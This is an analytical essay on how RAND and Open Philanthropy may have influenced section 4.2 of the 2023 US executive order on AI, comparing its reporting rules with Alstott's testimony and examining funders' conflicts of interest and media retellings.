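Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, so that the president could direct industry to meet defence needs. The Act is best known for letting the government put its own orders ahead of other customers' orders, but it also lets the government demand information from companies. Section 4.2 relied on this second power. It connected the reports to the Act's purpose by stating that they would help ensure the "continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI", including for national defence and the protection of critical infrastructure.

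Opponents objected that this stretched a law about industrial production to supervise a commercial technology. Most AI developers were not filling defence orders, and Congress had not voted to make them report on their safety tests. Defenders could answer that the Act defines national defence to include protecting critical infrastructure, and that the Commerce Department had long used the Act to survey industries. Those surveys are a better precedent for a single questionnaire than for section 4.2, which required reports "on an ongoing basis" from companies that might not yet have built anything. No court appears to have ruled on the objection before the order was revoked.

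Section 4.2 still required only reporting, not a license, and gave no official the power to forbid a training run or delay a release. A company whose model did badly in a red-team test had to report the result and any steps it had taken, and could then sell the model. Cruz wrote that the order let federal officials monitor "all companies developing, or even considering developing, an AI model". His next sentence mentions dual-use foundation models, but he never mentions the thresholds, which excluded nearly every company working on AI at the time.

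Opponents had some reason to see the order as a first step towards stricter rules. The Commerce Department could change the thresholds. Elsewhere in section 4, the order told the Department of Homeland Security to recommend ways of "regulating or overseeing" models that might help people make weapons of mass destruction, including requirements for safety evaluations. The order did not create a licensing system, but a later administration or Congress could have built one on such recommendations.

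### Alstott's six recommendations

Cruz's most specific evidence for RAND's influence was that the order "captures all six" of the recommendations a senior RAND official had made to Congress. He was referring to Alstott's testimony on 19 September 2023 to a subcommittee of the Senate's homeland security committee. Alstott said the views were his own, not RAND's. He wanted oversight of AI at every stage, from hardware through training to release, because once a developer has published a whole model online, nobody can stop it spreading. He was most worried about biological weapons, and warned that without safeguards AI would eventually let one person cause a pandemic that kills millions.

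| What Alstott recommended | What the order contained | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Large computing clusters must be reported and secured, with identity checks on customers who run very large computations | Reporting of clusters above 10^20 operations a second; proposed reporting and identity checks for foreign cloud customers | Partial |
| Developers of models above a threshold, perhaps 10^26 operations, must follow responsible security procedures | The same threshold; developers report their security measures but need not meet a standard | Partial |
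| Independent assessors examine advanced models before and during training and before release; unsafe models could be held back | Developers report their own test results; nobody can hold a model back | Slight |
| A safe harbour in which companies and government can share safety and security problems | Nothing comparable in section 4 | None |
| Gene synthesis companies, and makers of synthesis machines, must check who their customers are | A framework to encourage screening, including customer checks | Partial |
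| Synthesised genetic material above a set length must be screened for danger | The same framework; recipients of federal life-science funding must buy from suppliers who follow it | Partial |

The closest match is the general threshold of 10^26 operations, which Alstott suggested as the point at which strict security should begin and the order used for reporting. Alstott wanted developers above it to maintain proper security, but the order only required them to describe the security they had. A company that protected its model weights poorly could have complied by saying so.

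The order's reporting rule for computing clusters was looser than Alstott's proposal, which gave the example of a cluster with more than 10,000 advanced AI chips. Nvidia's H100, the leading chip of 2023, performs about 10^15 operations a second at the 16-bit precision common in training, so 10,000 of them reach about 10^19, a tenth of the order's limit. At full speed, that cluster would take about 116 days to train a model at the order's reporting threshold of 10^26 operations. A company could therefore have used a cluster too small to report to train a model that it still had to report. Counting operations at lower precision, which the chips perform faster, narrows the gap between the order and Alstott's proposal but does not close it.

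The largest difference is that the order leaves out the independent assessment. Alstott compared this assessment to the Federal Aviation Administration's review of rocket launches, for which American operators need a licence. He proposed a risk assessment before training, safety evaluations and red-team tests at regular intervals during it, and another review before release. If the assessors found a model insufficiently safe, its development and release could stop until the developer had fixed the problem. This is close to licensing, and it is the recommendation that a large AI company might most plausibly have used to keep smaller rivals out.

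Alstott's two recommendations on gene synthesis concern companies that make DNA to order and machines that let laboratories make their own. Someone with bad intentions could use either to obtain parts of a dangerous virus. Alstott wanted mandatory screening of anything longer than a set threshold, for example 50 base pairs (the units of DNA length). The order asked the White House science office for a framework that would "encourage" suppliers to screen orders and customers. Researchers with federal life-science funding would have to use suppliers who complied, but buyers without federal money could have gone elsewhere.

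Cruz was therefore right that Alstott's testimony and the order address many of the same subjects, but wrong that the order contains all six recommendations. Section 4 contains none of them in full. It has no equivalent of the safe harbour, and it omits the power to hold back an unsafe model.

These omissions do not prove that the White House rejected RAND's proposals. A president generally cannot require private companies to get a new licence without authority from Congress, and the Defense Production Act's power to collect information would have been a poor basis for such a requirement. Alstott was speaking to senators, so he could ask for things that only Congress could grant. The drafts he is reported to have worked on may never have included the independent assessment, in which case the order could still be close to what RAND submitted.

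### Other sources of the same ideas

The overlap also doesn't establish who got the ideas from whom. If Alstott was helping with the order when he testified, as Politico's reporting suggests, he may have been repeating in public what officials and advisers had already worked out together. The shared threshold would then suggest that he knew the drafts, but someone else could have proposed the figure.

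RAND had publicly recommended some of the ideas earlier. On 8 March 2023, Matheny gave the Senate's homeland security committee eight recommendations in *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI* (Matheny, 2023). One was to treat the powerful hardware used for AI as critical infrastructure, and to consider requirements for tracking where it went and what people did with it. Others were to spend more on defence against biological threats and to "consider" a regulatory framework that weighed AI's risks against its benefits. The testimony came the month before the award date of Open Philanthropy's first gift to RAND, which is weak evidence that the gift did not produce the advice, though Matheny had known the funder since his years at CSET.

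Alstott presented his June testimony to the House science committee, *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, as building on Matheny's earlier appearances, including Matheny (2023). Matheny named no threshold in March, and neither he nor Alstott mentioned the Defense Production Act in these two testimonies. The Act let the president require reports without waiting for Congress, so the advice that is supposed to have inspired section 4.2 leaves out a large part of how the section worked. RAND may have suggested the Act in private, but White House and Commerce Department lawyers already knew the law and could have thought of it themselves.

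Other parts of section 4.2 have clear precedents outside RAND. Dougall and Ostrowski list the voluntary commitments that leading AI companies made to the White House among the steps that led to the order. In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, promised to test their models before release, share information about risks with the government and protect unreleased model weights. The dangers they agreed to test for included biological weapons, cyberattacks, the effects of giving models access to tools, and self-replication. The order's interim list of red-team tests is very similar. The companies had limited most of their promises to models more powerful than the best then available, and the order's threshold of 10^26 operations has much the same effect.

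*Frontier AI Regulation*, a paper from the same month by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, proposed safety standards for the most advanced models, along with registration and reporting so that regulators could see what companies were building. It also discussed licensing. Staff from OpenAI and Google DeepMind were among its many authors. By the summer of 2023, several groups were recommending that developers report on their most powerful models, so an official could have picked up the idea without reading anything from RAND. The gene synthesis framework also had a precedent, because the order told the science office to draw on existing government guidance.

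RAND most likely contributed details, such as which computing clusters to count, what a developer should report about its security, and how to connect AI to the screening of synthetic DNA. Alstott's testimony is more specific on these points than the companies' commitments, and they are where people with his technical background would have been most useful to the staff writing the order.

### Technical help and agenda-setting

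White House policy staff usually start an executive order by working out what the president wants to do and writing a first draft, often with help from the agencies that will carry it out. The Office of Management and Budget then circulates the draft to the affected departments, and the Justice Department checks its form and legality. Outside experts mostly take part early, when officials ask them for briefings, memos, comments on a definition or, sometimes, suggested wording. Officials have many chances to change what an outsider submits, but the public does not see the changes.

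This is close to ordinary business for RAND, which runs four research centres for the federal government. Matheny and Alstott had both worked at the White House science office and the National Security Council, so they knew the people involved and what a usable draft looked like, and officials had reason to trust them. But RAND's staff sent in drafts as employees of a private institute, while Buchanan, whom Matheny had brought into the White House, answered to the president and was subject to federal ethics rules while he worked there.

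An AI researcher quoted in Politico's story, as cited by Liberty Nation, distinguished between a "technical assistance operation", which helps an administration draft and carry out its own priorities, and an "influence operation". The researcher thought RAND had crossed the line by serving as "the initial recommender for key provisions". This test depends mainly on whether RAND persuaded officials to adopt new policies, not on how much of the order it drafted at their request.

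This makes the spokesperson's explanation awkward for RAND. Describing the work as initial recommendations may have been meant to make it seem less important than drafting, but making initial recommendations is what the critic had in mind. RAND would have been in a better position if it could have shown that the White House had decided to require reports before asking for help designing them.

There is some evidence that the White House was already moving toward reporting requirements. By July 2023 it had negotiated voluntary promises on testing and security from AI companies, and turning those promises into required reports was a natural next step. Whoever drafted section 4, RAND did not set the agenda for the whole order, which also covers subjects far from RAND's recommendations, including visas for AI specialists, competition in the chip industry, discrimination in housing and health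 care, and the effects of AI on workers.

Technical help is also hard to separate from agenda-setting when the help consists of choosing a number. Even if officials had already settled on reporting and asked RAND only where to put the threshold, the answer would have decided which companies had to report. If 10^26 operations was several times, but less than ten times, what the largest earlier system had used, a threshold of 10^25 would have covered at least one existing model. The seemingly technical choice between the two thresholds would then determine whether the rule applied to products already on the market or only to future ones. An outside expert who makes that choice has some influence over policy, even when officials give clear instructions.

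The public evidence better supports the claim that RAND helped design a rule than the claim that it persuaded the government to want one, which would be a larger role. To show the larger role, critics would need an email, a memo or testimony showing that an official took up a policy because RAND had proposed it.

### RAND's panel on existential risk

In March 2024, three months after Politico's story, RAND published a question-and-answer page about a panel at which five of its researchers discussed whether AI could threaten humanity's survival. In his letter, Cruz cited the page alongside his claims about the drafting of the order. RAND's newsletter summary, *Is AI an Existential Risk?* (2024), mentions neither the order nor Open Philanthropy, and there is no sign that RAND meant the panel as a reply to Politico.

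The panel is relevant to another part of the criticism, that RAND had adopted effective altruism's view of AI as a possible cause of human extinction. The five researchers disagreed about the danger. The Debrief's *Navigating Humanity’s Greatest Challenge Yet*, which gives the longer account, reports that Jonathan Welburn and Nidhi Kalra doubted that AI was currently an irreversible threat. Welburn worried more about inequality, and Kalra about climate change and nuclear war, which she thought AI might make worse. Edward Geist was unsure how serious the danger was. Benjamin Boudreaux saw a threat to humanity's future, but he meant a slow loss of the institutions and activities that make life meaningful. Only Alstott focused mainly on weapons, and he said the return of smallpox was one thing that kept him awake at night.

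RAND's researchers do hold a range of opinions, which makes RAND look less like an institution with a party line. But that range is weak evidence about the order, because an institute with many opinions can still send one researcher's proposals to the White House. The person reported to have worked on section 4 was also the panellist whose fears are closest to its contents. He told the panel that AI could supply the knowledge that would-be makers of biological weapons lack, and section 4 sets a special threshold for biological models and has a subsection on screening synthetic DNA. Kalra's and Welburn's doubts would matter here only if one of them, or a colleague who shared those doubts, had also helped with the drafts.

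RAND could settle most of this by describing what it did. In his letter, Cruz asked RAND to explain its role in the drafting in detail and to name everyone at RAND who had worked on the order or advised the government about it, by 27 September 2024. No full answer appears to be public.

### What the revocation ended

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, within hours of taking office. The reporting requirement and its threshold of 10^26 operations lost their force, because Congress had never passed a law requiring developers to report large training runs or computing clusters. The Commerce Department had proposed a rule in September 2024 that would have made the reports quarterly, but had not finished it when Trump took office.

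Revoking the order did not withdraw everything that agencies had already produced. Companies could still voluntarily use the guidance NIST had published on managing the risks of advanced models. The White House science office had issued its framework for screening synthetic DNA, and in May 2025 Trump ordered the office to revise or replace it. The 2023 order's provisions on DNA screening overlapped with two of Alstott's recommendations, and a Republican administration evidently considered the subject worth keeping.

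The order's short life also shows that a think tank gains much less from influencing an executive order than from influencing a law. In response to a new order that Trump signed on 2 June 2026, Third Way (2026), a centre-left policy group, complained that presidents had set up and scrapped the rules for the most advanced models several times since 2023. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, describes the new order as mainly a cybersecurity measure that directs agencies to strengthen their systems and evaluate the cyber abilities of advanced AI. According to the Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *Taxpayer Watchdog Responds to New AI Executive Order* (2026), the review of new models is voluntary and companies do not need approval before release.

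The 2026 order also sets up a clearinghouse for sharing information about vulnerabilities. This resembles Alstott's safe harbour, the one recommendation with no counterpart in section 4 of Biden's order, more closely than anything in that section does. There is little reason to expect RAND's influence in an order from the president who revoked Biden's, so the likeness is a reason to be careful with Cruz's method. People who work on the same problem often arrive at similar proposals, so a match between testimony and an order is weak evidence that the witness wrote the order.

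## Whether the funding created a conflict of interest

Cruz told Matheny that RAND's part in the executive order was unsurprising, because RAND had close ties to companies that benefited from it. In the letter that the Senate Commerce Committee published and in others to federal agencies, he argued that Open Philanthropy has ties to OpenAI and Anthropic, that it pays for policy staff and research, that the people it pays for favour rules on advanced AI, and that those rules help the two companies. In a passage that the Washington Examiner quotes, Cruz worried that fellows were shaping policy "to benefit their organizations' funders and not the American people".

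All four claims have to be true for this to be regulatory capture, but a conflict of interest requires much less. A donor who owns shares in an AI company and pays for work on AI policy has a conflict even if the policy doesn't raise the shares' value and the donor never thinks about them. A conflict can exist even when it is fully public, and failing to disclose one is a separate fault.

Nobody disputes that Open Philanthropy paid for fellows and research. The other claims are less certain.

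### Grants, shares and board seats

Open Philanthropy's tie to OpenAI began with a gift of $30 million over three years, which it explained in *OpenAI general support* (2017). OpenAI was then a nonprofit, so the money bought no shares and could earn no return. The Chronicle of Philanthropy calls Open Philanthropy an "early backer" of OpenAI, a phrase that more often describes an investor.

Open Philanthropy gained influence over OpenAI through its grant. Holden Karnofsky, who then ran Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversaw its safety and governance work. Open Philanthropy expected to gain more from this partnership than from anything OpenAI did with the money, and it hoped that involvement with a leading developer would help it shape discussions of AI policy. Cruz's argument, however, holds only if OpenAI's interests influenced Open Philanthropy.

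Open Philanthropy had a conflict of interest when it made the OpenAI grant. Two of its technical advisers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, worked at OpenAI and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy relied largely on its technical advisers when it judged OpenAI to be one of the two organizations that best fitted its criteria. It disclosed these relationships on the grant page. Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021, according to Fortune (2025), so both the grant and his board seat were over by the time of the executive order.

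Moskovitz still owned shares in Anthropic when Biden signed the order, and shares, unlike a grant, gain value when the company prospers. The Amodeis and five others founded Anthropic in 2021, and the Examiner describes Moskovitz as a major investor in its first funding round, which raised $124 million that year.

Karnofsky had an interest in Anthropic through his wife, Daniela Amodei, the company's president. WFTV's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* values the seven co-founders' promise to give away 80 percent of their shares at $112 billion, based on the price at the company's stock market debut. That implies an average holding of about $20 billion, though the shares were worth far less in 2023. When Karnofsky left Open Philanthropy's staff in 2024, he wrote in *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* that his work no longer involved much grantmaking.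 He thought Open Philanthropy would benefit from less ambiguity about his role in its funding decisions, especially given his marriage. He stayed on its board, and Anthropic later hired him.

Cruz's letter to RAND leaves out the closest link between the policy grants and an AI company. Luke Muehlhauser leads Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI governance and policy, according to his staff profile there. In 2023, while Open Philanthropy was funding RAND and Horizon, he was also a director of Anthropic, so he had a legal duty to a company that the policies would affect. He left the board in 2024 to focus on his work at Open Philanthropy, according to Anthropic's *Jay Kreps appointed to Board of Directors*. By some accounts, he left because the seat conflicted with Open Philanthropy's policy advocacy.

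Cruz focused instead on Matheny, who was one of the first five members of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the trust holds a special class of stock that lets it elect and remove some of the company's directors, and eventually a majority. The trust is supposed to make Anthropic weigh the public's interests against those of its stockholders. Anthropic calls the trustees "financially disinterested" and has since said that they own no shares and take no part of its profits. Matheny therefore could not have made money from a rule that raised Anthropic's value.

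His power over the company was also limited. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (Stein-Perlman, 2024) argues that stockholders can apparently overrule or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic has not published what majority they would need. The trust appointed Kreps, a software executive, after Matheny had left.

Matheny stepped down as a trustee in December 2023. Anthropic said in a notice, which Stein-Perlman reproduces, that he left to preempt possible conflicts with RAND's policy work. Cruz wrote nine months later as if Matheny were still a trustee. The mistake matters less because Matheny was a trustee while RAND was advising on the order. His resignation also shows that the people involved took a possible conflict seriously, though only after Biden had signed the order.

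Tasha McCauley was an adjunct senior management scientist at RAND and, until November 2023, a director of OpenAI. OpenAI said its independent directors held no equity. There is no public evidence that she worked on the executive order, and she is unlikely to have acted for OpenAI's commercial interests, since she voted to remove Altman. Cruz's own footnote on her cites a news report about former directors' warnings against letting AI companies govern themselves.

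| Tie | Kind of interest | Could the person or funder profit? | On 30 October 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy and OpenAI | Grant, with a board seat | No | Over |
| Moskovitz and Anthropic | Shares | Yes | Current |
| Karnofsky and Anthropic | Marriage to a co-founder | Yes, through her shares | Current |
| Muehlhauser and Anthropic | Board seat | Not known | Current |
| Matheny and Anthropic | Trusteeship | No | Current |
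| McCauley and OpenAI | Board seat | No | Current |

Federal criminal law bars officials from taking part in a matter that would affect the finances of an organization where they are a director or trustee, even if they own no shares in it. Muehlhauser's and McCauley's board seats would have counted under that law if they had worked on the order as officials, and Matheny's trusteeship might have. But the law covers government employees, so it did not apply to a grantmaker, or to a think tank's staff when they sent the White House advice.

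### What the funder wanted from policy

In 2019 Open Philanthropy worried that attention to AI might bring premature regulation, but by 2023 its position had changed considerably. In April 2023 Muehlhauser published *12 tentative ideas for US AI policy*, which suggested mandatory testing, a way to shut down large training runs quickly, and licences for large computing clusters and for developers of the most advanced models. These proposals went further than the executive order, which required no licences.

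The claim of favouring rules is well founded for the funder. It also fits Alstott, who wanted independent assessors with the power to hold back an unsafe model. It is weaker for the fellows, some of whom have argued publicly against heavy regulation.

Cruz attributes the similar aims of Open Philanthropy and Anthropic to money. A simpler explanation is that the same group of people had worried about AI for years, which led some of them to found or invest in a company and others to fund policy work. The dates favour this explanation. Open Philanthropy was already treating AI as an outstanding cause when it explained its OpenAI grant in 2017, four years before Anthropic existed. Moskovitz's shares in Anthropic therefore cannot have started the interest in AI risk, though they could have influenced later choices, such as which rules to support.

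The conflict remains even if those involved share a belief in the policy, and that belief makes the conflict harder for them to see. A donor who sincerely believes a rule will prevent a catastrophe has little reason to ask whether it will also help a company the donor partly owns.

### Whether the rules help large AI companies

A licensing system can keep newcomers out through the cost of lawyers and safety staff, and through standards that regulators tend to base on what established companies already do. Delay also puts newcomers at a disadvantage. A start-up with eighteen months of cash that waits six months for permission has lost a third of the time it can survive on that cash, while a company with other products can keep selling them.

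In 2023 some of the companies with most to gain from such barriers asked for something like licensing. In May Altman proposed a licensing agency to senators, and added that the law should not hold back smaller companies, researchers and open-source projects. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, suggested licences for the most capable models and for the data centres that run them. In July Dario Amodei told the same Senate subcommittee that new models should have to pass safety tests before release, which is close to a licence. But IBM opposed a new agency and wanted rules for particular uses of AI, and Google preferred to rely on existing regulators. Both were much larger than OpenAI or Anthropic, so big companies did not all favour licensing.

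Cruz's last claim therefore has some force against the licensing framework that Blumenthal and Hawley proposed, but Congress never enacted it. The claim has much less force against the executive order, which required reports from developers above a very high threshold of 10^26 operations. An H100 chip working at 40 percent of its theoretical maximum needs about 69 million hours to perform that many operations. At a rental price of $2 an hour, the computing alone costs nearly $140 million. A start-up would therefore have to report only if it could pay for such a training run, in which case it could also afford to write the reports.

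If anything, the order placed a small burden on the largest developers and none on their smaller competitors. That advantage for smaller companies could shrink as computing gets cheaper, because the order's threshold is fixed. If the price of computing fell to a tenth, a training run at the threshold would cost $14 million, and the rule would begin to apply to start-ups. Lawmakers can prevent this by adding a minimum company size. California's SB 53, passed in 2025 with Anthropic's support, applies its heaviest duties only to companies that develop very large models and have annual revenue above $500 million.

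Large companies can still gain from rules that burden them. They may accept light duties to avoid heavier ones, and the order's reporting requirement was light for companies that had already made similar promises to the White House. They may also gain when debate about distant dangers takes time away from rules on discrimination or copyright, which would affect their present business. The critics in Politico's first story feared something close to this, and companies could benefit in this way even if the rules did not keep new competitors out.

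Research on capture in AI policy gives some support to this second worry. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts. The experts were mainly concerned that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that overemphasized some goals at the expense of others. Fifteen of them identified agenda-setting as a way the industry exerts influence. These are expert opinions about the industry as a whole, not measurements of what Open Philanthropy did, but they differ from Cruz's view that too much regulation is the sign of capture.

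Cruz's version has nevertheless lasted. In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, accused Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, replied that Clark and Dario Amodei were not faking their concern. He relied on his long experience of judging what companies say, which is some evidence but not proof. The same article cites Liron Shapira, a commentator on AI safety, who agreed that Anthropic's staff were sincere but thought the company benefited from presenting safety as a problem it could solve. A company can benefit from a rule its staff sincerely support, so an argument about motives cannot show whom the rule helps. That depends on the rule's thresholds, its costs and who pays them.

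### Moskovitz's shares and the 2025 transfer

Moskovitz had a direct financial interest in Anthropic from 2021 until early 2025, and Open Philanthropy funded Horizon's fellows and RAND during those years. The size of his interest in 2023 is not public. Reports at the time put Anthropic's value that spring at roughly $4 billion, a small fraction of its value two years later.

Moskovitz does not seem to have needed money from the Anthropic stake. *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife* (Coacci, 2025) describes the couple as giving away a $20 billion fortune. They had donated more than $4 billion by November 2025, including over $600 million that year, which was more than the reported value of the stake. Personal enrichment is therefore an unlikely reason for him to fund policy work, but someone who plans to give everything away may still want to have more to give.

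The couple moved their Anthropic shares into a nonprofit vehicle in early 2025, according to Forbes reporting cited in Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted*. Forbes estimated the stake at $500 million that November. The Examiner reports that Moskovitz made the transfer to avoid the appearance of a conflict. Protos quotes his reply, "Our Anthropic shares are entirely in our foundation — no personal benefit," in an article about a viral post whose writer accused Anthropic of using fear of AI to raise the value of those shares, an accusation Protos did not check.

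The transfer largely answers the charge that Moskovitz now stands to get richer. American tax law forbids a private foundation to use its assets for its donors' private benefit, so he and Tuna cannot spend the gains on themselves. The transfer does not address the charge about 2023, because he made it more than a year after both Politico stories.

The donated holding also gives the foundation an interest in Anthropic's success. Forbes later estimated it at up to 0.8 percent of the company. If that percentage had not fallen since, the holding would be worth as much as $7.7 billion at the May 2026 valuation of $965 billion, and as much as $12 billion at the stock market debut valuation of $1.5 trillion. Good Ventures' latest tax return shows total assets of $10.1 billion. A rule that cut Anthropic's value could therefore take billions of dollars from causes unrelated to AI, such as malnutrition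 and animal welfare. Nobody would profit personally from the holding, but a grantmaker that depended on the money would have a reason to care about Anthropic's value.

Outsiders cannot easily tell who controls the Anthropic shares. Moskovitz says they are in "our foundation". Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, wrote that they had not literally gone to Coefficient, which is legally separate from Good Ventures. Good Ventures is the obvious candidate, but its tax return does not confirm that it holds them. The return lists hundreds of public stocks by name but groups private investments under general headings, so Anthropic does not appear in it.

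Coefficient is also likely to receive money from Anthropic's staff. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* reports that it is a favourite of Anthropic's executives and will probably be one of the two main channels for new AI fortunes. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* describes Coefficient as the biggest of the organizations that could benefit. Transformer discloses that it receives money from Coefficient.

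Open Philanthropy's money came mainly from Moskovitz's Facebook fortune, so Cruz was wrong to call it "the charitable arm of these AI companies" in his 2024 letter. Large gifts from Anthropic's founders and employees would make that description less far-fetched. Coefficient's chief executive has said of AI companies that "you don't necessarily want them regulating themselves". When more of Coefficient's donors own shares in an AI company, its grants will show how far it acts on that view.

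### Disclosure and the conflict-of-interest policy

Most of the ties were public before the first Politico story. Open Philanthropy had published the OpenAI grant in 2017, and Good Ventures lists it too. Anthropic named Moskovitz as an investor when it announced its first funding round in 2021. The company announced Matheny's trusteeship on 19 September 2023, the day of Alstott's testimony and six weeks before the executive order. Calling this a secret network would be unfair, although a reader had to visit several organizations' websites to connect the ties.

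However, Open Philanthropy had become less open about personal relationships. When it published the OpenAI grant in March 2017, it still disclosed such relationships in its public write-ups. That August it generally stopped, and it removed most of the older disclosures from its website. Its *Relationship Disclosure Policy* gives the privacy of staff and grantees as one reason. Staff who investigate grants must still disclose relevant relationships to the people who approve the grants, but the public usually cannot see these disclosures.

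Open Philanthropy's internal rules are fairly demanding. Its *Conflict of Interest Policy (Summary)*, whose present version dates from 2025, requires investigators to list relationships and financial interests that could affect their grants and to update the list at least once a year. The legal team reviews the list and can require an investigator to tell the approvers, have an independent reviewer assess the grant, or withdraw from it. Staff may not trade shares in companies on a restricted list. The policy covers perceived conflicts as well as actual ones.

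These disclosure rules cover any interest that might cause a conflict, which seems to include Muehlhauser's seat on Anthropic's board. If the same rules applied in 2023, he should have disclosed the seat before working on grants for AI policy. Open Philanthropy has not said publicly how it handled the RAND and Horizon grants, so he may have stepped aside, or an independent reviewer may have checked them. The summary's examples include an employee whose spouse is an executive at a grantee and an employee who sits on the board of a company that Open Philanthropy pays for services. It does not mention a grant that pays for advice on regulating a company where a staff member is a director.

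The summary also does not mention the donors' own investments. The policy applies to Open Philanthropy's "team members", and its rules on shares cover what staff may buy and sell. Every employee could have followed it while Moskovitz owned part of Anthropic. This is a serious gap for an organization that gets most of its money from one couple. The 2025 transfer dealt with one shareholding but did not change the published rules.

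No public record shows whether RAND told the White House that Matheny, its president, was an Anthropic trustee, or whether he stayed out of work that affected the company. Cruz asked RAND to name anyone whom another organization had paid for their work at RAND. That question would not have covered Matheny's trusteeship or McCauley's seat on OpenAI's board, because neither was payment for work at RAND.

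## How the stories changed the argument over AI safety proposals

A senator deciding in 2023 whether to support licensing for advanced AI models could ask which models the rule would cover, whether tests could detect a dangerous one, and how much the delay would cost a small company. Politico's stories raised the separate question of who had paid the people who wanted the rule.

That suspicion predated the stories. In May 2023 more than 100 AI professors, along with company executives, signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, reported in August that some people dismissed the statement as an industry ploy to promote AI products or influence regulation. They had helped collect the signatures, and replied that most signatories were academics who did not work for industry. Two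 months later, Politico added specifics to the suspicion by reporting that Open Philanthropy funded the pay of congressional fellows and naming Senate offices where they worked.

### From a grant to a motive

The argument that grew out of the stories begins with Open Philanthropy's grants, which connect the fellows with RAND, CSET and OpenAI. Writers then treat the connected people as a single actor, usually called a network, and explain the licensing proposal by giving the network a motive, such as profit or ideology. This makes licensing look like something the network wants for itself, without anyone having to examine how licensing would work.

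The grants are documented, but they do not make the recipients a unified group. Horizon's fellows have worked for both parties, and some have argued in print against heavy regulation. Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott (2025), in *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value*, drew on dozens of interviews with people in and around effective altruism and found that even its members still disagreed about whether AI safety deserved priority. A researcher at Open Philanthropy described "a little bit of a disconnect" between the movement's leaders, who had turned towards existential risks, and everyone else.

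Even if the stories were right about the motive for the proposal, that would not show whether the proposal was sound. Whether 10^26 operations was a sensible reporting threshold depends on what models trained with that much computation can do, not on Alstott's contacts with people at Open Philanthropy.

### How the claim changed in the retelling

In the sentence Lazzaro quotes, Politico's October story described the fellows as "closely tied" to an influence network that was pushing Washington to focus on long-term risks. The Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative news service, attributed that aim to the fellows themselves, writing that they were working in these offices "to shift policy focus" to existential risk. The New American, a magazine of the right-wing John Birch Society, described them as "strategically placed", although fellows chose which offices to approach.

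Lazzaro's newsletter for Fortune presented the affair as a story about industry. She wrote of "Silicon Valley forces" working on officials from the inside, and compared the fellowships with the nearly $69 million that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent on federal lobbying in 2022. She also cited *Citizens United*, the 2010 Supreme Court ruling that let companies and interest groups spend without limit on elections. Companies lobby for their own benefit, and her comparison implies that the fellowships served the same purpose, but she gave no evidence for this. She did not mention Horizon or any reply from Open Philanthropy.

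The Daily Caller News Foundation made the story about party politics. It called Open Philanthropy "left-wing billionaire-backed" and added that Moskovitz and Tuna give overwhelmingly to Democrats. It also reported that Altman had led a fundraising round for Asana, Moskovitz's software company. The donations are evidence of the couple's politics, but the article also lists two Republican senators among the fellows' hosts. The article leaves out the charge that licensing would protect large companies.

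It was fairer than Lazzaro in one respect, because it included a denial from Mike Levine, an Open Philanthropy spokesman, who had told Politico that the organization "did not play an active role in screening, training, or placement of fellows". The denial fits the groups that Horizon ran independently better than it fits the 2022 fellows, whom Open Philanthropy had planned to choose itself. However, Levine also said that Horizon's founders had started the fellowship as consultants to Open Philanthropy.

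The New American made the harshest accusations. It said that rich companies were stirring up fear to win policies that would help their "bottom line", and that Open Philanthropy was following an "authoritarian playbook" to expand government control. It also cited Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, who said that only some companies could cope with licensing and that it would entrench monopolies. The magazine paraphrased her as contending that Open Philanthropy wants licensing because it would protect the firms in its network, but the words it quotes from her don't address anyone's motives for supporting licensing.

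The magazine also reported that Open Philanthropy had given $5.2 billion to the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit behind the extinction statement. That would be about sixteen times what Good Ventures gave away in the year to June 2023, so the writer almost certainly meant $5.2 million.

None of these three accounts mentions effective altruism, so their readers could not know that the funder had worried about AI for years before Moskovitz had a stake in Anthropic. Money or party loyalty therefore became the obvious explanation for its actions.

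Writing about RAND in December, Liberty Nation described effective altruism as an ideology made famous by Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whom a jury had convicted of fraud the month before. It did not claim that he gave RAND money. It also said that the executive order's reporting requirements nearly duplicate Open Philanthropy's "privacy priorities", which is probably a slip for "policy priorities", since reporting training runs to the government has little to do with privacy.

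| Retelling | Who was behind it | Suggested motive | Reply included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lazzaro | "Silicon Valley forces" | Commercial gain | None |
| Daily Caller News Foundation | A left-wing couple's "vast network" | Politics, with business ties | Levine's denial |
| The New American | "Deep-pocketed companies" | Profit and government control | Levine's denial |
| Liberty Nation | Effective altruists and technology companies | Ideology and company interests | None |

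The first three writers relied on the same Politico story but inferred different motives from it. Politico had reported who paid whom, which was not enough to establish which motive was right.

### The same argument about Eric Schmidt

Politico had published a similar story in March 2022 about Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. His philanthropic company, Schmidt Futures, was indirectly paying people who worked in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. A for-profit company cannot sponsor staff under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act. Schmidt Futures instead gave money to the Federation of American Scientists, a nonprofit, which placed fellows in the government.

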